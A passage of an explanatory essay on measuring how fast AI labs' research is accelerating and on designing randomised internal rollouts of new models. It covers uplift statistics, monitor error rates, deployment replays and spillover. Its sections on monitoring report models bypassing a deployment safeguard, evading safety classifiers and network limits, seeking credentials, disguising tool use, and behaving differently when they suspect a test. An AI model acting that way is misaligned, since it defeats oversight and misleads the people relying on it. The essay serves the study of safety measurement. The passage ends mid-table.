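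The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt thinks the one for labour could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, which makes a big difference:

| Speed-up of everyone's work | AI progress if the labour exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic uses a doubling of overall progress as a warning threshold, and it had said that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, a doubling would take an uplift of 40, but under Greenblatt's formula it would take only about 5.3. So either the fourfold figure did not measure what it seemed to, or the company was using an unpublished and much more reassuring model of how research works.

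The lab can apply the same steps to its own trial. Suppose coding was half of the new-model group's work, and the group writes 20% more code than the comparison group, with no difference in quality. Its total output would rise by about 10%, research would speed up by 5%, and overall progress would speed up by 3% or 4%. So a difference that staff would notice every day might barely affect when the next model is ready.

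An average over all staff can mislead in another way. Suppose 20 of the lab's 800 people come up with most of the ideas that improve its models. If the new model speeds up the other 780 by half and does nothing for those 20, the average uplift will be nearly 50%, but the lab may still be short of good ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic described its own gains as similarly concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Giving those 20 more weight would be sensible, but a trial with so few people can detect only a very large effect on them. The lab would probably learn more by interviewing them and looking closely at what they did with the model.

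### Why Anthropic's progress has sped up

METR has also measured the progress of a whole lab and asked how much of it was due to AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, most of which METR could not publish. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

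The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest internal models. People outside the labs could not have seen that part of the trend. The result surprised some specialists; Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

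METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

The share matters because Anthropic's safety policy is concerned with acceleration that comes from AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses its threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI, rather than more computing power, is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered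 it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Cotra estimates how much AI has sped up labour by working backwards from the doubling in overall progress. If AI has doubled the pace of progress while training compute grew no faster than before, improvements in methods must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, the faster pace gets harder to keep up, so Cotra puts the current speed-up in labour at around 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12 times. The two figures are close, but self-reports have often been too high, and Cotra's estimate depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration.

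Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training compute, which METR ruled out, is the computing power that produces the final model. R&D compute is what researchers use to try out ideas. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers *K* times as productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them about *K* times as much R&D compute. Putting both into Greenblatt's formula gives

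$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

so AI earns 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Of METR's 80%, that leaves 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's analysis, cites as evidence an Anthropic researcher who told METR that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, and that code no longer was. The analysis's main weakness is its assumption that extra compute always costs the same. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, because the company has to buy more chips or take them away from training and from customers. If compute became more expensive as Anthropic used more of it, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling to bring AI's share back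 to 80%.

Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither, so AI caused the whole 80%. But 44% is the better answer to how much AI would have achieved with the old amount of compute. A regulator deciding whether to limit R&D compute needs the 44% figure, and Tadepalli makes his argument with such limits in mind.

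In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic showed no such jump that year but had one of similar size in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. METR believes that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued, but the public cannot check its evidence.

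### What a randomised rollout could add

This argument lacks a direct measurement of how much a better model speeds up researchers when everything else at the lab stays the same, and a randomised rollout would provide one. Both groups would work at the same company in the same month, with the same training methods. If Anthropic had just discovered a better way to train reasoning models, both groups would know about it, so the difference between them would still be due to the model.

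The lab could also test Tadepalli's argument fairly easily by recording how much compute each group uses for experiments. If people with the new model start 40% more experiments, that supports the idea that more productive researchers need more compute. If they use no more compute than their colleagues, the argument looks weaker.

A more ambitious lab could randomise both things, by dividing its 800 staff into four groups of 200:

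| | Usual compute budget | Larger compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous model** | 200 people | 200 people |
| **New model** | 200 people | 200 people |

If the new model adds 5% to people's output on the usual budget and 15% on the larger one, compute was holding them back. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are supposed to describe this constraint, but nobody has measured them this way. Doing it well would be hard because the typical error on the difference between the two gains is twice as large as the error on the new model's average effect. The lab would therefore need four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the average effect.

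One trial still covers only the step from one model to the next. A series of trials would come closer to measuring the combined effect of AI over a year or more, which is what METR and Tadepalli disagree about. According to Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to speed up everyone's work by a factor of about 3.7 to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast without extra compute. If a lab got there from almost no help through five successive models, each would have to make people about 30% faster than the one before. If trials kept finding gains of that size, METR's estimate would be much more credible, although errors in each trial would add up. Consistent gains of only 5% would be strong evidence that something else was responsible for the faster progress.

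Even then, some effects could not be measured. When someone in the new-model group finds a better training method, the whole lab adopts it, so the comparison group benefits too and the measured difference shrinks. The most valuable discoveries may take six months to show up in a finished model, long after everybody has access to the new one. The two groups also share one pool of chips, so if the new-model group takes a larger share, the comparison group will slow down and the new model will look better than it is.

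## Measuring misbehaviour during internal use

The trial that measures uplift can also show whether the new model misbehaves more often than the old one. Misbehaviour is harder to count than finished work, because it is rare, the user may not notice it, and people can disagree about whether an action was acceptable. The lab has to log staff sessions, run a monitor over the logs, have people review what the monitor flags, grade each confirmed case by severity, and divide the number of cases by the amount of use. A mistake at any of these steps can make one model look better or worse than it is.

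### From session logs to a rate

A session here is one job somebody gives a model, from the first instruction to the last action. Its log should contain the instructions, the model's written reasoning, every command the model ran and the results.

Gaps in the logs are easy to miss, because an unrecorded session produces no flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters and the logging of flagged traffic for about 50,000 contractors. Before the trial, the lab should test each model with a few harmless sessions that ought to trigger the monitor, and check that they reach the reviewers. It should also check which kinds of work the monitor covers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended its monitoring to most other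 internal use of its frontier agents only after its models had caused incidents.

If 800 staff each run 20 sessions a day, the lab has 16,000 sessions to check daily. At ten minutes per session, that would take more than 300 full-time reviewers, so a monitor has to read everything and pass a small share to people. Anthropic did this on a much larger scale when it searched 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review. That was still far too many for people to read, and Anthropic used its own models to help work out what had happened.

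OpenAI's monitor grades each case for severity from 0 to 4. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Overstating confidence or success usually counts as low severity. The lab should report each level separately, because a combined total would consist almost entirely of minor cases.

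Many cases are a matter of judgement. In one, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so the model edited the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI's monitor rated this severity 3, but another reader might think the user had more or less asked for the exception.

Reviewers who know which model they are judging may settle doubtful cases differently for each one. Suppose each group has 30 equally doubtful cases, and reviewers who expect trouble from the new model confirm 20 of its cases but only 15 of the old model's. The new model then has a third more confirmed cases solely because of what the reviewers expected. The lab can prevent this by mixing the two groups' flagged sessions in random order and removing the model's name and any dates or settings that would reveal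 it. Two people should judge each session separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Reviewers may still recognise a model by its style, so the lab should check the blinding here too.

The lab then has to choose whether to measure misbehaviour per session, per hour of agent work or per person. If the new model misbehaves in twice the share of sessions but those sessions last three times as long, its rate per hour is a third lower. Both rates are useful, but the model also affects how many sessions people start and how long they last. Comparing the number of cases per person assigned to each model avoids this problem and gives the intention-to-treat effect on misbehaviour. If staff run 30 sessions a day with the new model instead of 20, at the same risk per session, the lab will have 50% more incidents even though the model is no more prone to misbehave.

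### What monitor errors do to the rate

A monitor misses some misbehaviour and flags some innocent sessions. If *p* is the true share of sessions with misbehaviour, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of innocent sessions that it wrongly flags, then the share of all sessions it flags is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 1 session in 10,000 and the new one in 2, and the monitor wrongly flags 10 in 10,000:

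| Cases per 10,000 sessions | Old model | New model | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True misbehaviour | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Flags, if the monitor catches 80% for both models | 10.8 | 11.6 | 7% |
| The same, after reviewers remove the false alarms | 0.8 | 1.6 | 100% |
| After review, if the monitor catches 80% for the old model and 40% for the new | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

If misbehaviour doubles, the number of flags rises by only 7%, so people have to review the flags and remove the false alarms. The remaining counts are too low because the monitor misses some cases, but the ratio between the models' counts is right if the monitor misses the same share of each model's cases.

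The lab has to use the same monitor, settings and review for both groups, even if it worries more about the new model and wants to watch it more closely. If stricter settings catch 80% of the new model's misbehaviour and the usual ones catch 40% of the old model's, the new model will appear to misbehave twice as often even when the true rates are equal. If the new model needs stricter monitoring for safety, the comparison group should get it too.

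Even the same monitor may catch less misbehaviour in one model than in another. OpenAI's monitor reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning. The lab should use sessions that people have already judged to measure, separately for each model, how much misbehaviour the monitor catches.

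OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports one such check. On 21 real internal sessions that people had graded as severity 3, the monitor gave that grade or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, it did so only 69% of the time, though it almost always gave them at least a 2. These are good results, but 21 cases is a small sample. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could be missing up to 13% of such cases, and the test can't include cases that people haven't found.

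New kinds of misbehaviour are harder for the monitor to grade correctly. OpenAI tested this by removing one category at a time from the monitor's instructions and having it grade cases of that kind. The monitor still graded 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Since reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, they could have missed more than half of the serious cases of a kind they had not anticipated. OpenAI was developing extra checks to send unusual cases at grades 1 and 2 to reviewers. A lab could also have people read a random sample of grade-2 sessions from both groups.

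### How many sessions the lab needs

Finding out that a kind of misbehaviour exists takes much less data than finding out which model does it more often. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 sessions, there is a 95% chance of at least one case in 30,000 sessions. Conversely, if the lab sees no cases in 30,000 sessions, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* sessions without a case is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

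To compare two models with rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of sessions needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

for the usual 5% test with 80% power. Telling 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 sessions per group. The lab would then expect about 47 cases from one model and 24 from the other, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

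With 400 staff in each group running 20 sessions a day, a group produces 8,000 sessions a day:

| Old model's rate | Working days for a 95% chance of one case | Working days to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38 | 294 |

These figures assume that the monitor and reviewers catch every case. If they catch half, both tasks take twice as long. A one-month trial has about 21 working days. For a behaviour that the old model shows once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of that length could reliably detect an increase only if the new model showed the behaviour at least about 2.2 times as often.

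The figures are also valid only if sessions are independent, which is unlikely when each person contributes hundreds. One engineer may work on deployment scripts all month and hit the same safeguard every day. Cases would cluster even more if misbehaviour spread from one agent to another.

Suppose only 1% of staff do the kind of work that triggers the behaviour, and the behaviour occurs in 1 in 100 of their sessions. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the group of 400 now needs about seven working days instead of four for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the lab starts with 50 users, there is a 61% chance that none of them does that kind of work, and the lab could then monitor them for a year without seeing the behaviour. The first users should therefore come from as many teams as possible.

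Clustering affects the comparison even more. If eight of the lab's 800 staff do all the work that triggers the behaviour, a random draw will split them six to two, or more unevenly, more than a quarter of the time. A six-to-two split would make one model look three times as bad as the other even if they behaved identically, and running the trial for longer would not correct this. Even a correlation of 0.001 between one person's sessions would lengthen the comparison from 29 working days to about 71, using the design effect from earlier with sessions in place of teammates. The lab can reduce the problem by stratifying by type of work, or by randomising tasks so that the same people use both models.

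Discovering new failures depends on how many sessions the lab observes and how varied they are, so randomising does not help. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour period of alignment testing before the company made the model available in its internal agent tools. A team ran about a dozen kinds of test and found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

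The lab needs a comparison group to say that a change in the rate is due to the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the median variation in a category's rate was larger over the weeks a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may have caused part of the variation within a single model's use, but a lab that compared October's incidents on the old model with November's on the new one would face the same problem. If one group uses the old model and another uses the new one during the same weeks, such changes affect both groups equally.

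### Replaying old work with the new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a way to compare models before anyone uses the new one. They call it deployment simulation:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
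4. AI graders count the known kinds, and the resulting rates serve as forecasts for the new model.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and check the forecasts.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, after removing identifying information. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour ranged from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. The simulation's accuracy was 84% when the researchers included the other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception.

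OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. A lab could use such forecasts to notice a large change, but not to distinguish a 20% increase from no change.

The method did less well against the simple alternative of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate, but their main test did not support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It is therefore most useful when the new model behaves quite differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast matters most. The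 researchers fixed their final forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released, but before looking at the data they used to check them.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the method considerably more reliable.

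The audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common and was the only new one in the period. Under the rule of three, the study's largest sample, about 700,000 conversations, would rule out any undetected behaviour more common than 1 in 230,000. The researchers set a much weaker limit of about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours.

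### Replaying coding sessions

Internal coding work is harder to replay than chat, because an agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the harm the lab is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore had another AI model simulate the commands' results. To make them realistic, it gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past commands and their results, and read-only access to some services.

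Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They showed another model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, almost exactly the 50% that guessing would produce. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the misbehaviour rates were close to those in the real sessions.

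A lab should run a replay before a randomised rollout. A replay gives both models exactly the same tasks, so the comparison does not depend on which group the heavy users of deployment scripts end up in, and nobody has to be exposed to the new model.

The replay covers only the next turn of a conversation that somebody had with the old model. It can't show what staff will ask for once they know that the new model can work alone for a day, or how they will respond when the model goes wrong. It also leaves out the real consequences of what the model does. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes a similar simulation for customer-service agents, notes that replacing live tools with imitations leaves the live tools' lasting effects on other systems untested.

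A randomised rollout can supply what the replay lacks and also test the replay's forecast. If the replay predicts half as many serious cases with the new model, the lab can check whether the new-model group has half as many as the comparison group in the same month.

### Results from internal coding agents

OpenAI has used replays of its employees' coding sessions to compare successive models. It judged GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all the difference was in low-severity behaviour, and the rate of severity-3 behaviour was 0.01% for both. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what code it could change, and act when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI reported that the next generation, GPT-5.6, more often went beyond what users wanted than GPT-5.5 did, but still rarely.

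GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

If the two models were equally likely to trigger a serious flag, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. However, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

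Astra's less revealing reasoning could account for part of the improvement. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, the true rates would be nearly equal. A gap that large in detection rates seems unlikely, because OpenAI also found that highly destructive actions are generally visible from the commands alone. But these figures are counts of the monitor's flags, and a blind review of all 107 cases would have made the comparison more convincing.

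Anthropic reported that during live internal use, Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic later gave the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1.

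Anthropic's rate of 0.01% is lower than Astra's 0.063%, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave better. Anthropic's rate is per completion, which is a single response from a model, and a long coding session may contain hundreds. At 1 case per 10,000 completions, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include one. The companies also use different monitors and count different things. Even OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.5 and Astra are not directly comparable, because OpenAI increased the number of categories it tracked from 6 to 11 between the two.

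If serious misbehaviour in the 800-person lab were as common as in the Astra replay, the lab would need about 30,000 sessions per group to detect a difference as large as the one between Sol and Astra. Collecting them would take about four working days, before allowing for clustering. At GPT-5.5's rate of 0.01%, detecting a doubling would take about a month and a half. The lab can run a replay first to estimate which case is closer to its own, then decide how long the trial should last.

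### What internal use cannot show

Some harms are so severe that a lab can't wait for them to appear during internal use. If a model would do something catastrophic once in 10 million sessions, 400 staff would need about 15 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and a replay of a million conversations would probably miss it. Stopping rules can limit the damage from a first case, but they can't prevent that case. The lab therefore has to look for such behaviour with deliberately difficult tests in an isolated environment.

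Staff also use a model differently from how the public does. The behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT included reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, which are unlikely to come up when engineers are fixing training code. Few employees will try to trick the model into helping with a crime. OpenAI therefore treats its coding replays mainly as evidence about internal risk.

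Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled nearly 100% of conventional test sessions as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed ones. Replaying chats therefore seems to avoid most of the problem.

The coding replays were less successful. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This suggests that suspicion expressed in its reasoning does not explain Astra's better result, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception in six artificial environments,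 found such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not strong evidence about the model's alignment.

Real internal use is better evidence in this respect because the work is not a test, but models can mistake real work for one. The Next Web reported that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. AI lab staff are especially likely to cause this confusion, since part of their job is to test models.

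The lab can count how often each model mentions during the trial that it might be being tested. It is better to report the misbehaviour rate for all sessions first, and then show how much the rate changes without the sessions where this happens. If the new model suspects a test more often than the old one, comparing only the remaining sessions will mean comparing the models on different kinds of work.

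## When the groups affect each other: contamination and spillover

In a lab, the comparison group rarely shows exactly how people would work without the new model, because its members share offices, code and chips with the people who have it.

Statisticians call the missing condition the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It holds if each person's result depends only on that person's own assignment. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when person *i* gets the new model and 0 when they keep the old one, the assumption is

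$$Y_i(z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_n) = Y_i(z_i)$$

Without it, an engineer could have a different result for each of the roughly 10<sup>239</sup> ways of choosing 400 people from 800. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, point out that an experiment could not meaningfully estimate average effects if each person's result could depend in any way at all on everyone's assignment. The lab therefore has to decide how its staff are likely to affect one another and design the trial accordingly.

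In an AI lab, they do so in at least five ways:

- **Code.** Engineers on the old model build on functions that a colleague's new model wrote.
- **Tools.** A team with the new model speeds up the system that tests everybody's code.
- **Favours.** Someone without the new model asks a friend to run a difficult problem through it.
- **Computing power.** People with the new model start more experiments, and everyone else waits longer for chips.
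- **Training data.** The new model writes practice problems or grades answers, and both groups train their experimental models on the results.

The favour is contamination, in which people use the model assigned to the other group. The rest are spillover, in which one person's access changes someone else's results. Contamination nearly always makes the groups look more alike than they should, while spillover can make the measured effect too small or too large.

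The table shows what happens if staff would produce 100 units of work a month when nobody has the new model, and those who get it produce 130:

| | New-model group | Comparison group | Effect the trial shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups do not affect each other | 130 | 100 | 30% |
| A fifth of the comparison group uses the new model | 130 | 106 | 23% |
| Improvements by new-model users help everyone else by 10% | 130 | 110 | 18% |
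| New-model users take chips, and everyone else loses 10% | 130 | 90 | 44% |

In the third row, the new model has raised its users' output by 30%, but the trial shows an increase of 18% because it compares their output of 130 with the control group's 110. The trial understates the model's effect by more when the model is more useful to the whole lab.

In the fourth row, the trial overstates the gain instead of understating it. The average across both groups has risen from 100 to 110, so the lab gets 10% more done, less than a quarter of the gain the trial shows. Some of the new-model group's gain came from taking chips their colleagues would otherwise have used, which won't be possible once everyone has the new model. Aronow and Samii give a similar example, in which an urban renewal programme in one town draws investment away from others.

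Both kinds of spillover can occur in the same trial. They may cancel out, but the lab could not tell this from the two groups' averages.

### When the comparison group uses the new model

Contamination has been common in workplace trials of AI. Microsoft ran a series of experiments at companies using its Copilot assistant, and reports that in many of them, members of the control group used AI against the study's rules. The company, which sells Copilot, concluded that there is no longer such a thing as a "non-user". It did not publish how many people broke the rules, so readers cannot work out how much this reduced the measured effects.

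One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, where patients who are not given the drug probably can't get it. Microsoft's control groups, for example, could open a public chatbot on their phones. A lab's trial of an unreleased model is more like a drug trial, because the model runs only on the lab's own servers and the lab can restrict it to the accounts of the 400 people assigned to it.

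Some staff will still get around this restriction by asking a colleague to run a prompt for them, which is hard to detect because the log shows only that colleague's name. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion that could help, an "amnesty" at the end of the study in which people can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. Employees have more to lose than volunteers, so the lab would have to promise that managers will not see the answers.

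Some of the experts would remove rule-breakers from the data, but this can distort the result more than the contamination does. Suppose the comparison group includes 100 enthusiasts, who complete more changes than their colleagues whichever model they use, and the lab drops 40 of them for borrowing the new model. With the figures from the earlier example, the group's average falls from 9 changes a month to 8.7, so a true effect of one change a month looks like 1.3. The intention-to-treat comparison avoids this bias.

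The lab can then correct for contamination as before, by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in usage. In the table's second row, the groups differ by 24 units and their usage by 80 percentage points, and 24 divided by 0.8 gives the correct 30. This works only if there is no spillover. If the new model also adds 10 units to the output of everyone who does not use it, the comparison group averages 114, the difference between the groups falls to 16, and the same calculation gives 20.

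### Direct, indirect and total effects

That 20 is a real effect of the new model, though not the one the lab was looking for. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran gave names to the different effects in 2008, in a framework that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarises:

- The direct effect is the change in a person's result when only that person's assignment changes and everyone else's stays the same.
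- The indirect effect is the change when other people's assignments change and the person's own stays the same.
- The total effect combines the two.
- The overall effect is the change in a whole group's average, compared with a group in which nobody has the new model.

With half the staff on the new model and helpful spillover, the figures are

$$\underbrace{130-100}_{\text{total: }30} = \underbrace{130-110}_{\text{direct: }20} + \underbrace{110-100}_{\text{indirect: }10}$$

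The average across both groups is 120, so the overall effect happens to be 20 as well. Randomising individuals measures the direct effect, which is how much an engineer would gain by getting the new model while half her colleagues have it. The lab's managers want to know what happens if everybody gets it, which also depends on the indirect effect.

Indirect effects can be large. Aronow and Samii analysed an experiment in which researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 American middle schools to host an anti-conflict programme, then invited half of the eligible students in each to take part. Participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to wear the programme's wristband than students at schools without the programme. Students who did not take part but had a friend who did were about 15 points more likely to wear one. Comparing participants only with those friends would have shown about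 half of the total effect.

To separate such effects, Aronow and Samii classify people by their exposure to the treatment through others as well as by their own random assignment. A lab would have four categories: people who have the new model and work with others who have it, people who have it but whose close colleagues do not, people who do not have it but work with people who do, and people who neither have it nor work with anyone who does. The lab could use its code review records to identify who works together.

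Comparing the categories directly would be misleading because they contain different kinds of people. If half the staff get the new model, an engineer with one close colleague has a 50% chance of working with a user, while one with ten has a 99.9% chance. The people with no contact are mostly those who work alone. In a simulation based on real school friendships, Aronow and Samii found that a simple comparison gave an indirect effect nearly twice the true size. They correct this by giving more weight to people whose category was unlikely for them, which the lab can do because it knows the odds of the draw. Weighting can't help with engineers who have ten close colleagues, because they have practically no chance of avoiding contact. The lab would need to give the model to fewer people or assign it to whole teams at random.

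### When AI changes who works together

A map of working relationships may also go out of date during the trial. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, by Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), describes a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some of them got an AI assistant that drew on the firm's knowledge, and the others worked as usual. After three months, the people with the assistant had come to work and share knowledge with more colleagues.

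HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* reports that staff given an AI assistant gained about 7.8 working relationships each, compared with 1.1 in the control group. For knowledge-sharing relationships, the figures were 5.2 and 0.8. Technical specialists gained more of these than sales staff did, possibly because the assistant made it easier for others to see what to ask them.

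If access to the new model has a similar effect in a lab, the model's users will have more contact with the comparison group as the month goes on, and spillover will grow. The firm's experiment compared AI with no AI, so replacing one model with a better one might have a much smaller effect. A coding agent could reduce contact by answering questions that engineers used to ask one another. The lab can check whether code reviews between the groups become more or less common during the trial.

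The experiment may have had some spillover of its own. According to one version of the paper's abstract, the researchers randomly assigned "members of 42 teams", which could mean that teammates ended up in different groups. The other version, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, says they assigned the teams themselves. If they split teams, some of the 1.1 relationships the control group gained may have been with colleagues who had the assistant. The true effect on the network would then be larger than the difference between the groups.

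### Keeping the groups apart

Randomising whole teams is the most useful precaution, because people exchange most of their code, advice and favours within their own team. If four fifths of the spillover in the earlier example stayed inside teams, the comparison group would gain 2% instead of 10%, and the measured effect would be 27% instead of 18%. However, a trial that randomises teams needs more people than one that randomises individuals. If two teams constantly review each other's code, the lab can assign them together, but each time it does this it has fewer units to randomise.

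Some teams do work that affects all staff, whichever group they are in. If the team that runs the lab's testing system uses the new model to cut the wait for results from 20 minutes to 15, all 800 staff benefit, so the difference between the groups does not change. Grouping staff differently for randomisation cannot fix this. The lab can list such improvements, estimate separately how much time each one saves, and report the total beside the trial's result.

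To measure spillover within teams, the lab can vary the share of each team that gets the new model. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* describes the two-stage design that Hudgens and Halloran proposed. The lab would first draw lots to decide each team's share, such as nobody, half or everyone, and then draw the people within each team. The results might look like this:

| Share of the team with the new model | Output of people who have it | Output of people who do not |
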